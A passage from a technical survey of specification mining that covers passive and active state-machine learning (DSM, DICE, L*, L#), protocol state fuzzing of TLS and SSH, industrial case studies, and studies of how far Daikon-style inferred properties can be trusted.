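The k-tails rule treats two states as different if a single continuation is missing from one of them, even if the traces just happened not to include it. *Deep Specification Mining* (Le and Lo, 2018) uses a neural network to make this comparison less strict. Its tool, DSM, generates thousands of tests for a Java class and records the order in which they call its methods. It trains a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, to predict the next call. DSM then builds a prefix tree from a selection of the traces and describes each state numerically by which methods the program has already called and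 the probability the network assigns to each method coming next.

DSM uses two standard clustering algorithms to group states with similar numbers, then merges each group into one state. The right number of groups is unknown, so DSM tries 2 through 20 groups with each algorithm, which produces 38 machines. It estimates each machine's precision and recall from the traces and keeps the best one.

Le and Lo tested DSM on 11 classes for which researchers had written correct state machines by hand. DSM's average F-measure, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low, was 71.97%. DSM recovered two of the machines perfectly but scored only 22.21% on ArrayList, Java's standard resizable list. The best earlier method averaged 56.13%, so the reported improvement of 28.22% is relative and amounts to about 16 percentage points. The earlier methods had only a fraction of the traces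 in this comparison, because some ran out of time or memory on the full set. With all the traces, the average for k-tails with k = 1 fell from 54.70% to 33.42%.

DICE, the tool in *Adversarial specification mining*, tries to improve the traces by searching for tests that break the rules it inferred from the six templates. The search repeatedly changes a set of tests and keeps the most promising. Tests that break a rule score highest, followed by tests that satisfy it, because a small change to a satisfying test is often enough to break the rule. Suppose the rule is that a collection's `isEmpty` returns false only after a call to `add`. A test that calls `add` and then `isEmpty` satisfies the rule, but replacing `add` with `addAll`, which inserts several items at once, breaks it.

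DICE keeps the rules for which it found no counterexample and uses them to work out which methods are allowed in each state. It then merges states that allow the same methods. It also assumes that a method such as `isEmpty`, which only reports on the object, leaves the state unchanged. On the same 11 classes, with the score for DSM measured again, the F-measures included:

| Class | DSM | DICE |
|---|---|---|
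| ArrayList | 23.9% | 29.2% |
| LinkedList | 38.4% | 100% |
| Socket | 60.4% | 76.0% |
| StringTokenizer | 96.7% | 100% |
| Average of all 11 | 68.4% | 87.8% |

On three classes for which experts had labeled every possible rule, the directed tests refuted over 93% of the incorrect ones. An ordinary test generator left more than four times as many incorrect rules unrefuted. But the directed tests had a modest effect on the final state machines. With tests from the ordinary generator, DICE still averaged 84.1%. When DSM received the directed tests, its average fell to 63.4%. Most of DICE's advantage over DSM therefore seems to come from how it merges states.

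Rules about two events also have limits. One of the 11 classes splits a text into pieces and has a method that restarts from the beginning. Once the pieces run out, a program must not request another until it calls that method. This rule involves three events, and DICE has no template for it.

### An attempt on autopilot software

The 11 classes have 100 analyzed methods in total, and their tests produce a separate, fairly short sequence for each object. Mashhadi and Hemmati (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Practicality of Specification Mining Algorithms*, tried state machine learning on a much larger program, a commercial drone autopilot with over 500,000 lines of code. They hoped that a state machine of a faulty run would help developers find the bug. They chose two bugs at random, ran the tests that reveal them, and gave the traces to a freely available tool that implements several merging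 methods and can attach conditions on variables to the transitions.

Recording everything produced hundreds of gigabytes within minutes. The developers then named the functions and variables that mattered for each bug, which reduced the traces to between 60,000 and 200,000 events, but the tool still could not process them. Mashhadi and Hemmati removed repeated events with unchanged values, which shortened some traces by 98% but also removed evidence that some methods use to decide which states to merge.

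The tool was run in 60 configurations on each trace, and 75% of the runs failed. In 40% of all runs it exceeded the five-minute time limit, in 28% it overflowed the call stack, and in 7% it ran out of main memory. The runs that exceeded the time limit took hours and sometimes days, so the limit itself was not the real obstacle. Part of the problem was the implementation. For example, the tool scored possible merges with a recursive search that could not handle large trees but could be rewritten as a loop.

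The other 25% of runs produced state machines, but these were too general to be useful. In one case the developers had selected two functions that always alternated, and the tool attached no conditions to the transitions. To find the bug, the developers needed the values of the variables when the autopilot went wrong, but the state machines did not contain them.

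## Learning state machines by querying the running system

The five recorded file sequences do not show whether a program may read a file four times, but anyone who can run the program can try it. Active learning builds a state machine from such experiments, choosing each one based on the earlier results. Gold's hardness result does not apply here, because it concerns examples that the learner did not choose. Most active learning algorithms descend from L\*, which Angluin (1987) published in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*.

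L\* assumes a teacher who knows the correct machine and answers two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular sequence is allowed. In an equivalence query, it presents a complete machine and asks whether that machine is correct. If it isn't, the teacher returns a counterexample, a sequence that one of the two machines accepts and the other rejects. Membership queries alone can't identify the correct machine, because any finite number of answers fits more than one machine.

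### When two prefixes lead to the same state

Under the earlier file rule, a program may read only while the file is open, and it must close the file before it ends. The same continuations are allowed after "open" and after "open, read". Different continuations are allowed after "open" and after "read", because "open, close" is allowed and "read, close" is forbidden.

Two prefixes are indistinguishable, and lead to the same state, if every continuation makes both sequences allowed or both forbidden. The smallest correct machine has one state for each group of indistinguishable prefixes. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite state machine can express a rule exactly when the number of these groups is finite.

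The k-tails rule compares only short continuations from the traces, but an active learner can test any continuation. It can't test all of them, so L\* starts with very few and adds others as needed. If two prefixes differ on a tested continuation, they must lead to different states. Otherwise, L\* treats them as leading to the same state until an answer shows that they don't.

### Filling in the observation table

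L\* stores the answers in an observation table, with a row for each prefix and a column for each continuation. A cell contains 1 if the prefix followed by the continuation is allowed and 0 if it is forbidden. Some prefixes represent states, and the others extend one of those prefixes by one event to show where a transition leads.

L\* can build a machine only when its table is closed and consistent. The table is closed if every extended prefix has the same row as some representative. Otherwise, some transition leads to a state that has no representative yet. The table is consistent if, whenever two representatives have the same row, appending the same event to both always gives matching rows. If some event gives different rows, the two representatives stand for different states.

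For the file rule, L\* starts with the empty prefix as the only representative and no continuation. The answer is 1, because a program that never touches the file obeys the rule. The answer for "open" is 0, because the file is still open at the end. No representative has that row, so the table is not closed. L\* makes "open" a representative and asks about its three extensions:

| Prefix | Role | Nothing added |
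|---|---|---|
| (empty) | representative | 1 |
| open | representative | 0 |
| read | extension | 0 |
| close | extension | 0 |
| open, open | extension | 0 |
| open, read | extension | 0 |
| open, close | extension | 1 |

The table is now closed and consistent and gives a two-state machine. Every event leads from the first state to the second. From the second, "close" leads back to the first, and the other events change nothing. This machine accepts "read, close", which reads a file that was never opened, so the teacher returns that sequence as a counterexample.

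L\* adds every prefix of the counterexample as a representative, here "read" and "read, close", and asks about their extensions. Now "open" and "read" have the same row, but adding "close" gives 1 for one and 0 for the other. The table is inconsistent, so L\* adds "close" as a second column:

| Prefix | Role | Nothing added | "close" added | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | representative | 1 | 0 | Closed |
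| open | representative | 0 | 1 | Open |
| read | representative | 0 | 0 | Error |
| read, close | representative | 0 | 0 | Error |
| close | extension | 0 | 0 | Error |
| open, open | extension | 0 | 0 | Error |
| open, read | extension | 0 | 1 | Open |
| open, close | extension | 1 | 0 | Closed |
| "read" or "read, close", then any event | extension | 0 | 0 | Error |

The table now has three different rows and is closed and consistent again, so it determines the transitions. For example, "open, read" has the same row as "open", so a read leaves the machine in Open. The teacher accepts the resulting machine, which is correct for the file rule and has an explicit Error state that it never leaves. L\* has used 22 different membership queries and two equivalence queries.

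### The number of queries

Prefixes that lead to the same state of the correct machine have identical rows, whatever the columns are, so the table never has more distinct rows than the correct machine has states. Every counterexample adds at least one distinct row, so learning a machine with n states takes at most n equivalence queries.

Adding every prefix of a long counterexample is wasteful. Rivest and Schapire found a more efficient method, and the University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* use it to derive a bound. The learner replaces a prefix of the counterexample with the representative of the state that the proposed machine reaches after that prefix, then makes a membership query on the result. The query returns the correct answer when nothing is replaced and the proposed machine's wrong answer when everything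 is replaced, so the answer must change somewhere in between. A binary search finds that place with about ten queries for a counterexample of 1,000 events.

In the file example, replacing "read" with "open" in "read, close" changes the answer from 0 to 1. The continuation "close" therefore distinguishes "read" from "open", so "read" needs its own state. The learner adds only a row for "read" and a column for "close", which reduces the total from 22 to 17 membership queries.

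With this method, each new state brings at most one new column. The table ends with at most n columns, n representatives and nm extensions, where m is the number of different events. If ℓ is the length of the longest counterexample, the number of membership queries is at most about

n²(m + 1) + n log₂ ℓ

Most real systems return an output for each input instead of reporting whether a sequence is allowed, so the suitable model is a Mealy machine, a state machine whose transitions carry both an input and an output. A membership query then means resetting the system, sending it the inputs and recording its outputs. The cells of the table hold these outputs instead of 0 or 1, and the rest of the method is much the same.

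### Replacing the equivalence query

A running system can answer membership queries but can't confirm that a proposed state machine is correct. Access to the source code doesn't solve this problem in general, because the equivalence of a program and a state machine is undecidable, as Fica and Otop (2025) note in *Active Automata Learning with Advice*. In practice, the learner sends the system more test sequences and compares its outputs with the machine's predictions. Any disagreement is a counterexample. If the learner finds none, it stops and reports the machine.

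The simplest tests are random sequences. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compared equivalence queries with random sampling. If the proposed machine is wrong on at least one sequence in 1,000, there is about a 1% chance that 4,600 independent random tests will all miss the error. But this guarantee holds only for sequences drawn the same way as the tests. The inputs a system receives in use may be very different, particularly if an attacker chooses them.

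The alternative is a conformance test suite, which is exhaustive under an assumption about the system's size. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026), in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, call a test suite k-complete if it exposes every incorrect machine, provided that the system has at most k more states than the machine under test. One standard construction combines three parts:

- an input sequence that reaches a known state
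- every possible sequence of up to k + 1 inputs
- continuations that check which state the system has reached

With k = 0, this means trying every transition once and checking where it leads. A larger k is needed because an extra state can lie several steps away from every known one. For a machine with n states and m inputs, the suite has roughly n × m^(k+1) sequences, multiplied by the number of continuations, so each additional hidden state multiplies its size by m. With ten states and ten inputs, the first two parts alone give about 100 sequences for k = 0, 1,000 for k = 1 and 100 million for k = 6.

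Many tools compromise by choosing the middle part of each test at random. They reach a known state, send some random inputs and then check the resulting state. On a large machine, this is far more effective than purely random testing, because random inputs alone rarely reach the deeper states.

One example is a device with ten digit keys that opens if someone enters the right six-digit code immediately after a reset. Until it opens, it answers every digit with "locked", and a wrong digit blocks it until the next reset. The correct machine has eight states: the start, one for each of the first five correct digits, the open state and the blocked state. At first every digit gives the same output, so the learner proposes a one-state machine that always answers "locked".

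A random six-digit test finds the code with a probability of one in a million. The probability that a million independent tests find it is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

In the other 37% of cases, the learner stops and reports a machine without the open state. For a 99% chance of finding the code, it would need about 4.6 million tests. A suite that is complete for seven extra states is certain to find it, but contains 100 million eight-digit sequences. Knowing only that the code has six digits cuts this to a million tests, one for each possible code. Only the equivalence query is difficult, because once the learner has the code as a counterexample, L\* can find the five states on the way to the open one with membership queries alone.

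### What newer algorithms save

*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) describes L# ("L sharp"), which stores all answers in a tree, like the prefix tree of passive learning, instead of a table. Two states in the tree are apart if some recorded input sequence produced different outputs from them. L# maintains a set of states that are all apart from each other and tries to identify their immediate successors.

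When a successor could still be either of two known states, L# queries the successor with a continuation that separates them. The output can't match both, so the query always rules out at least one. L\* fills in every cell of its table, including many that rule out nothing.

L# can also choose each input based on the previous output. In one example, five known states give three different outputs for the input a. One output identifies the state. The other two leave two candidates each, and a second input, chosen based on the first output, distinguishes them. This takes one query, whereas fixed continuations would take at least two.

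In the worst case, L# needs about as many queries as the best earlier algorithms. In practice, it needed between mn and 4mn queries to learn models of network protocols and bank cards with up to 66 states. For a machine with 66 states (n) and 13 inputs (m), that would be 858 to 3,432 queries, while m × n² is over 56,000. These figures leave out the tests that replace the equivalence queries. When Vaandrager and colleagues included those tests, L# and the three older algorithms they tried had very similar totals, apparently because the tests make up most of each total.

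More recent work therefore gives the learner information about the system. Fica and Otop let the user write rules stating that certain sequences are equivalent. For example, a rule can state that closing a connection twice has the same effect as closing it once, or that internal actions of two independent components can occur in either order. The learner rewrites each sequence into a standard form and checks whether it already has the answer. It also checks every proposed machine against the rules. If the machine treats two equivalent sequences differently, one of them must be a counterexample, and a single membership query shows which.

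The savings depend on the rule. For machines composed of two independent components, the rule about order reduced equivalence queries by 91–99% and membership queries by 45–83%. One such machine had 952 states and was composed of components with 28 and 34 states. Learning it took 4.4 million membership queries and 220 equivalence queries without the rule, compared with 1.2 million membership queries and four equivalence queries with it. For random machines in which repeating one particular action has no further effect, the average savings were only 15% of the equivalence queries and 5% of the membership queries. All of these machines were artificial. A wrong rule can also prevent the learner from finding the correct machine.

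Kruger and colleagues use knowledge about errors to shorten or skip queries. In many systems, an error is final. For example, once a network connection has closed, every further message gets the same response. In such systems, a tool can end each query at the first error. If it also has a reference, a state machine that predicts which sequences produce errors, it can skip those sequences.

They tested this on models of components from ASML, a maker of lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. The largest model had 115 states. With a reference that predicted every error correctly, the learner found all 115 states after sending 8,368 inputs on average, counting resets and tests. Plain L# had found only 27 states when it reached the limit of one million inputs, and a version given only the information that errors are final had found 73. But the researchers had extracted the perfect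 reference from the known model, and they consider such a reference unrealistic for ASML's components.

A cautious reference, which rules out only sequences that are certain to fail, is easier to get. For TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, one was derived by hand from the published standard, and it reduced the number of inputs for every TLS model. However, the algorithm that relies on a cautious reference can learn a wrong machine if the reference is incorrect. It did so in 55.6% of runs when four transitions of a perfect reference were changed, and in 87.1% of runs with references inferred passively from 10,000 random traces. Another variant, which uses the reference only as a hint, still learned the correct machine but was not much faster than using no reference.

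### Security protocols

All of the successful cases meet three conditions. The system must return to the same initial state before each query, usually by restarting or opening a new connection. It must be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same outputs. The number of different inputs must be small. The queried system can be software, a device or a neural network that processes sequences. Researchers at Radboud University built a Lego robot to press the keys of an internet banking card reader so that they could learn the reader's behavior. They also learned models of bank cards. These models had four to eight states and took between 855 and 1,696 queries each.

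Protocol messages contain keys, random numbers and checksums, so the number of possible inputs is practically unlimited. Researchers therefore write a mapper, a program that sits between the learner and the system. The learner chooses an abstract input such as "client key exchange", and the mapper builds a message of that kind that is valid for the current connection. It also reduces the system's reply to an abstract output. The learned state machine describes the order of messages but not the data in them, so it can't reveal an error that depends on a detail the mapper fixes or ignores.

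Writing a mapper takes time and expert knowledge. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (Irie, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) replaces part of this work with queries. A transition in these automata can have a condition such as "any number from 10 to 19". The learner starts with a few concrete values, generalizes them to ranges and corrects the boundaries when it receives counterexamples.

In *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations* (2015), de Ruiter and Poll learned models of TLS clients and servers and searched them for transitions that should not exist. The models had 6 to 16 states, few enough for a person to check on a diagram. They found new security flaws in three of the nine implementations: GnuTLS, OpenSSL and the one included with Java.

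The Java model had two paths to the exchange of application data, although the protocol has only one. The second path allowed an attack in which both ends treated the connection as secure while anyone on the line could read and alter the client's data. After Java's developers released a fix, the researchers learned a model of the new version and confirmed that the fix had solved the problem.

De Ruiter and Poll had no formal specification to compare with the models, so they relied on their own knowledge of the protocol to recognize a suspicious path. Their tests also could not reach every behavior. A backdoor that opens after a secret sequence of messages, for example, is a combination lock, and de Ruiter warns in his conference slides that the method "will not find carefully hidden backdoors".

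*Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning* (2025) applies the method to SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. In the Terrapin attack, an attacker inserts optional messages while the two sides are agreeing on keys. SSH developers responded with a stricter key exchange, in which the messages should follow one fixed order. The researchers learned 33 state machines from ten servers that support the stricter exchange, and found that seven violated its rules. They also found two critical vulnerabilities, one of which let an attacker run code on the Erlang programming language's SSH server without logging in.

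Learning the complete state machine of an SSH server is infeasible because of the many optional messages, and earlier studies left those messages out. The 2025 study could include them because it covered only the handshake at the start of a connection and only servers with the strict rules enabled. Under those conditions, a correct server has a very simple state machine, and any additional path is a violation.

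### Legacy and industrial software

Companies often depend on old components that nobody fully understands. Schuts, Hooman and Vaandrager used model learning at Philips to help replace one that starts up and shuts down the computers of an X-ray system. The new version had to behave exactly like the old one, which had no adequate specification. They learned a model of each version and compared the two models automatically. If the models differed on an input sequence, they ran that sequence on both components. If the components differed too, they had to change one of them. Otherwise, one of the models was wrong, and the learner could use the sequence as a counterexample to correct it.

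Comparing models learned from the old and new versions of a component exposed faults in both before Philips integrated the new one. The researchers started with a small set of inputs and gradually enlarged it to keep the number of queries manageable. With this approach, someone has to decide what the component should do only where the two versions disagree.

Smeenk, Moerman and colleagues (2015), in *Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software*, learned a much larger model. It describes the Engine Status Manager, a software component in Océ's printers and copiers, and has 3,410 states and 77 inputs. Learning it took around 60 million queries. An existing tool, LearnLib, easily constructed proposed machines but couldn't find counterexamples for some of them. The existing test methods that the researchers tried also failed.

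The reason is the size of the machine. Trying each transition once takes about 263,000 sequences, allowing for one hidden state takes 20 million, and allowing for two takes 1.6 billion, all before checking which state each sequence reaches. Smeenk and colleagues reduced that check to an average of about three test queries per state by using sequences that adapt to the outputs. They also built a model directly from the component's code and showed that it was equivalent to the learned one, so they know that the learner missed nothing, which tests alone could not have established. The first version of L#, six years later, still could not learn this component, because its tree would have needed about 25 million nodes.

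The largest trial by number of components took place at ASML. In 2020, Aslam, Cleophas and colleagues applied active learning to 202 components, with a limit of one hour each, and obtained models of 156 (77%). According to Vaandrager and colleagues, one of the trial's main conclusions was that the tests used in place of equivalence queries prevent the method from scaling up.

A component also has to work in isolation before a learner can query it. ASML's components exchange calls and replies, and some replies arrive later, during other communication. Hendriks and Aslam developed a framework that connects an isolated component to a learning tool and handles this communication systematically. But a model of one component doesn't describe how the components behave together. Hooimeijer, Geilen and colleagues (2022) write in *Constructive Model Inference* that the models that can be learned are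 often too small to represent large industrial systems. They developed another method that covers large parts of ASML's software, and the company now uses it.

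## How far inferred specifications can be trusted

If the recorded runs are a random sample, statistical methods can bound how often a mined property will fail in future runs. Several studies have compared mined specifications with ones written by programmers, or checked them on real code and counted the mistakes.

### What a sample of runs supports

Suppose someone writes down a property before running any tests, and that the property fails in a fraction p of all runs. The probability that n independent runs all satisfy it is

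(1 − p)^n ≤ e^(−pn)

Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, this probability is below 5% whenever p is larger than about 3/n. After n runs without a violation, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the property fails in at most about 3/n of runs. For 3,000 runs, this limit is 0.1%. The 95% means that if the failure rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of samples of this size would contain no violation. It is not the probability that the property is true.

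An inference tool tests many candidates and reports the survivors, some of which may have been lucky. Suppose it starts with M candidates. Any candidate that fails in more than a fraction p of runs survives with a probability of at most e^(−pn). The probability that at least one such candidate survives is then at most M × e^(−pn), even if the candidates are related to each other. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

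p = ln(M / 0.05) / n

For a million candidates and 3,000 runs, ln(20,000,000) is about 16.8, so the limit is about 0.56% for all the survivors at once. The number of candidates matters little because it enters only through the logarithm. Increasing it to a billion would raise the limit to 0.79%, whereas halving the number of runs would double the original limit to about 1.1%.

M has to count every candidate the tool could have reported, so a template whose constants come from the data counts as many candidates. For example, "x lies between a and b" has about 9 × 10¹⁸ versions if x is a 32-bit whole number. Even then, the limit for 3,000 runs is only 1.6%. Oca has a small M because its language model proposes few candidates and doesn't use the test results. But n can be as low as one, and the exact limit for a single run is 95%, even for a property fixed in advance.

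Here, n is the number of independent runs, not the number of visits to a program point. For a property of the 100 random arrays in the array-sum experiment, n is 100 and the limit is 3%, however many times the loop ran.

Precision can be very poor even when failure rates are low. If a million false candidates each fail in one run in 1,000, about 50,000 of them (5%) will survive 3,000 runs. All of these are false positives, even though their failure rate of 0.1% is well within the limit of 0.56%. Daikon's coincidence filter does not solve this problem, because it does not estimate failure rates.

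### Future inputs that differ from the tests

Both formulas assume that the runs are independent and that future inputs come from the same distribution as the tests. The range of 7 to 13 elements that Daikon reported for the array-sum program depends on the second assumption.

Test suites often break these assumptions because programmers write similar tests in similar ways. For example, *ClassInvGen* (2025), which describes a tool that infers properties of C++ data structures, used one set of tests to infer properties with Daikon and a separate set to check them. Some false properties passed both because both sets always added elements to a vector in increasing order, so the additional runs in the second set provided almost no new evidence about order.

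The 0.1% limit on a property's failure rate assumes random inputs, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. If one input in a trillion violates the property, random tests will almost never find it, but someone who finds it by reading the code can make the property fail every time by sending that input.

Rare modes of operation cause a similar problem without an attacker. Suppose a payment system enters a recovery mode in one run in 100,000, and a property always fails in that mode. There is a 97% chance that 3,000 random runs will miss the mode. The overall failure rate is 0.001%, so the limit is again correct. But it is useless to an engineer after a power cut, when the system is always in recovery mode. A limit for that mode requires runs in that mode, and ten such runs with no violation would give a limit of 26%.

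### Whether a log is complete

For state machines, the corresponding risk is that the traces lack some event sequence that the system can produce. *XLOG*, a Tel Aviv University project page, defines a log as k-complete for the k-tails rule if adding any further trace of the system would leave the learned machine unchanged. Nobody can check this directly, because the full set of traces is unknown, so Cohen and Maoz (2015), in *Have we seen enough traces?*, estimate the probability that a log is complete. Their framework covers k-tails and two other mining algorithms, and they tested it on 24 models from nine sources.

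Busany and Maoz (2016), in *Behavioral Log Analysis with Statistical Guarantees*, point out that this estimate has no statistical guarantee and propose a rule that does. Their version of k-tails builds its machine from the set of all sequences of k consecutive events in the log, so a trace changes the machine only if it contains a new sequence. The tool picks traces at random and stops after 130 in a row contain no new sequence. This gives 99% confidence that fewer than 5% of further traces would contain one. The formula for a single property would require only 90 traces, but Busany and Maoz use a more cautious confidence interval.

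The extra caution is useful because the tool could stop too early after each restart. If 5% of traces still contain something new, the probability of seeing 130 in a row with nothing new is about 0.13%, so about eight such restarts could bring the total risk of stopping too early to 1%. The 5% allowance is also generous, and reducing it to 0.1% would take at least 4,600 traces in a row with nothing new.

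The rule assumes that the log represents the system's normal use and that the system does not change over time. Busany and Maoz warn that this may be false for logs from tests, and they advise against using their method as it stands to judge a test suite.

A complete log, meaning one for which the inferred machine has stopped changing, also doesn't guarantee a correct machine. In the earlier file example, where the log may well be complete, the original k-tails rule with k = 1 produces a machine that wrongly accepts any mixture of reads and writes. More valid traces would never correct this, because the rule merges states too coarsely.

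In *Active Learning of Abstract System Models from Traces using Model Checking*, Jeppu, Melham and Kroening check whether a learned machine is complete instead of estimating how complete it is. Their method learns the machine from traces, derives conditions that must hold if it is complete, and tests those conditions on the implementation. The resulting machine covers all of the system's behavior over the chosen variables. The method requires an implementation that a tool can analyze, whereas the statistical methods need only a log.

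### Inferred and programmer-written contracts

Programmers who use the Eiffel language routinely write preconditions, postconditions and invariants in their code, so researchers can test Daikon against specifications that were not written for that purpose. Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer (2009), in *A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts*, ran Daikon on 25 classes, ranging from standard libraries to student code, and obtained over 19,500 clauses.

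Daikon produced about five times as many relevant clauses as the programmers had written, but it missed about 40% of theirs, so neither source could replace the other. Polikarpova and colleagues describe the programmers' contracts as generally partial and occasionally wrong.

In one study, about a third of Daikon's clauses were incorrect or irrelevant. *Understanding User Understanding*, by Staats, Hong and colleagues, reports that in the same study an average of 90% of the clauses were correct with large test suites, with a range from 40% to 100%. Much of that third was therefore probably correct but irrelevant. Trivial properties can make up most of a list of inferred invariants. *ClassInvGen* reports a review of 40 correct class invariants from Daikon, of which 27 stated only that the pointer to the object is not null and never changes.

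### Better coverage without better precision

Chircop, Colombo and Micallef (2017), in *Exploring the Link Between Test Suite Quality and Automatic Specification Inference*, kept the program the same and varied the tests. They built a system for bank accounts and payments with 1,549 lines of code, wrote a specification for it by hand, and ran Daikon with nine combinations of tests. Unit tests call individual parts of the program, and integration tests call several parts together. Branch coverage is the share of the program's alternative paths at decision points that the tests execute at least once. Four of the nine runs gave these results:

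| Tests | Branch coverage | Correct properties | Incorrect properties | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 unit tests with invalid requests | 7.2% | 188 | 517 | 26.7% | 20.5% |
| All 46 unit tests | 16.9% | 481 | 1,032 | 31.8% | 52.5% |
| All 94 integration tests | 86.7% | 878 | 2,294 | 27.7% | 95.8% |
| All 140 tests | 90.4% | 898 | 2,340 | 27.7% | 97.9% |

Recall rose with coverage because Daikon cannot infer anything about code that never runs. Precision hardly changed, because tests that reach new code add correct and incorrect properties in similar proportions. A branch counts as covered after a single execution, which is far too little evidence to rule out properties that held only by coincidence.

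The tests also used fixed values. In one, the account started with a balance of 35 and received a deposit of 100. Chircop and colleagues give "the amount is at least 35" as an example of a property that such a test supports, although the program should accept any amount from zero upwards. In other cases, Daikon reported that the amount is always 200, 100 or 50. It did not report in any of the nine runs that a deposit increases the balance by the amount deposited, although it has a template for this. Chircop and colleagues attribute the omission to the lack of varied inputs.

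The recall of 97.9% looks better than it is. While classifying the output, the researchers added to their reference list 311 properties that they judged correct and useful. Against the longer list, recall with all 140 tests was 77.7%.

### People as a filter

If about a quarter of the reported properties are wrong, a programmer could in principle read the list and delete the wrong ones. Staats and colleagues tested this with 30 students at two South Korean universities. Each student received one of three small Java classes on paper and spent 20 to 25 minutes studying it and writing properties of their own. They then had 35 or 60 minutes to go through a list of between 84 and 127 properties from Daikon, marking each as correct or incorrect.

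The researchers established the right answers by trying to refute each property, first with 100,000 random tests, then with a second test generator that ran for 24 hours, and finally by hand. They removed preconditions, whose correctness depends on what the programmer intended, and told the students to assume that the program had no bugs, so the students had to decide only whether a property was true of the code.

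On average, participants misjudged 9.1% to 31.7% of the correct properties and 26.1% to 58.6% of the incorrect ones, depending on the class and university. They misjudged incorrect properties most often for the simplest program, a stack. Random guessing would have produced an error rate of 50%.

For the stack, Daikon reported 55 correct and 30 incorrect properties. At the rates above, an average student in the weaker group would keep about 41 of the correct ones and 18 of the incorrect ones. The review would raise precision only from 65% to 70% and lose a quarter of the correct properties. In the best case, graduate students judging a matrix class, precision would rise from 82% to 93%, but the review would again lose about a quarter of the correct properties.

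Staats and colleagues could not explain the mistakes by program size, grades or programming experience, and there was no group of properties that everyone got wrong. An earlier study by Nimmer and Ernst found that removing incorrect properties was usually easy, but its participants could use a verifier. The students in the Staats study also had little time and did not know the code, so the code's developers might do better.

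### False alarms on real projects

An imperfect rule can still be useful if violations of it are often bugs. Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues (2016), in *How Good are the Specs?*, measured how often this was true for rules about Java's standard library. They studied 182 rules that other researchers had written by hand from the documentation and 17 that a tool had mined from large traces. They ran the tests of 200 open-source projects with a monitor that reported every violation.

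One of the handwritten rules requires a program to lock a synchronized collection, which several threads may share, while iterating over it. A violation of this rule revealed a real bug in TestNG, a widely used testing framework. But 82.8% of the 652 violations of handwritten rules that the researchers inspected were false alarms, as were 97.9% of 200 randomly sampled violations of mined rules.

In *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the handwritten rules on 18 larger and better-tested projects, where 86% of 742 violations were false alarms. Inspecting violations and reporting bugs in the original experiment took an estimated 1,200 hours. By the later study, developers had accepted or fixed 76 of the 95 reported bugs and rejected three. But only 11 of the 182 handwritten rules and three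 of the 17 mined ones had found any bugs.

These percentages measure the share of reported violations that are false alarms, not the share of rules that are wrong. Well-tested programs mostly obey correct rules, so the wrong rules cause most of the violations. Suppose that 90 of 100 rules are right and that the projects contain ten violations of them, all real bugs. If each of the ten wrong rules causes 20 violations, then 200 of the 210 violations, or about 95%, are false alarms, even though 90% of the rules are right.

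The researchers also counted a violation as a false alarm if the rule was reasonable but breaking it did no harm. For example, a program should normally close an output stream, but closing some kinds of stream has no effect. The high false-alarm rate for handwritten rules shows that inference causes only part of the problem. Even a rule taken from the documentation can be too imprecise for finding bugs.

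Earlier papers reported lower false-alarm rates. Legunsen and colleagues surveyed 17 papers on mined Java rules, and the seven that gave a rate reported between 0% and 73.9%. Only two of the 17 had confirmed their bugs with developers. In the others, the researchers often counted every violation as a bug or decided for themselves which ones were.

### Why precision ranges from 96% to 24%

All of the following figures are for Daikon:

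| Study | Programs and tests | What counted as right | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimmer and Ernst | 11 small Java programs; researchers improved most of the tests | ESC/Java proved it | 96% |
| Polikarpova and colleagues | 25 Eiffel classes; large test suites | Correct | 90% on average |
| Polikarpova and colleagues | The same 25 classes | Correct and relevant | About 67% |
| Staats and colleagues | 3 small Java classes; 1,000 random tests each | Neither tests nor reviewers could refute it; no preconditions | 65–83% |
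| Chircop and colleagues | 1 payment system; 140 tests with fixed values | Matched a required property, neither stronger nor weaker | 28% |
| Arvan and colleagues | 6 large Java projects; their existing tests | Followed from the code and the intention expressed in it | 24% |

Program size and test quality account for part of the range. A large project has many more program points, and its tests may reach some of them only a few times. Developers also write those tests to find bugs rather than to vary the values of every variable. But size alone can't explain the range, because the payment system is not much larger than the largest program in Nimmer and Ernst's study.

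The standard for "right" can change the figure even when the program and the tests are the same. Take a deposit method that adds a whole number to a balance without checking it. The programmer intends callers to pass only amounts of zero or more, and the written specification requires this. Suppose that a tool reports four properties:

| Reported property | True for every possible call | True for every intended call | Matches the specification exactly |
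|---|---|---|---|
| The balance increases by the amount | yes | yes | yes |
| The amount is at least 0 | no | yes | yes |
| The amount is at least −100 | no | yes | no |
| The amount is at least 35 | no | no | no |
| **Precision** | **25%** | **75%** | **50%** |

A verifier would change the count again, because it normally assumes preconditions instead of proving them.

The standard based on intention is not always the strictest. It accepts "the amount is at least 0", which the code does not enforce, but rejects a provable property if it merely describes a bug. Requiring an exact match particularly penalizes Daikon, because it rejects true properties that are too weak. The 28% for the payment system and the 24% for the large projects therefore measure different things, even though the figures are similar.

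Comparing two tools requires figures from the same programs, tests and judges. The false-positive rates of 18% for Oca and 76% for Daikon come from such a comparison. The 96% from ESC/Java and the 24% from the large projects do not, so the gap is not evidence that Daikon became worse or that either study made a mistake.

### Sources of error and their remedies

The right remedy depends on where the error came from:

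| Source | Typical error | What helps | What does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin tests | "The amount is at least 35" | More varied inputs; a verifier | More inputs of the same kind |
| Missing template | No rule that combines six conditions | A richer language for candidates | More tests |
| Poor choice of events | No rule about rejected requests | Recording more events or variables | More runs with the same recording |
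| Buggy runs | A property that describes the bug | Independent evidence of intention | A verifier that has only the code |

When tests provide too few samples, Chircop and colleagues recommend calling each function more often, with different inputs each time. Spreading new values over tests of different functions may still leave too few samples for each function.

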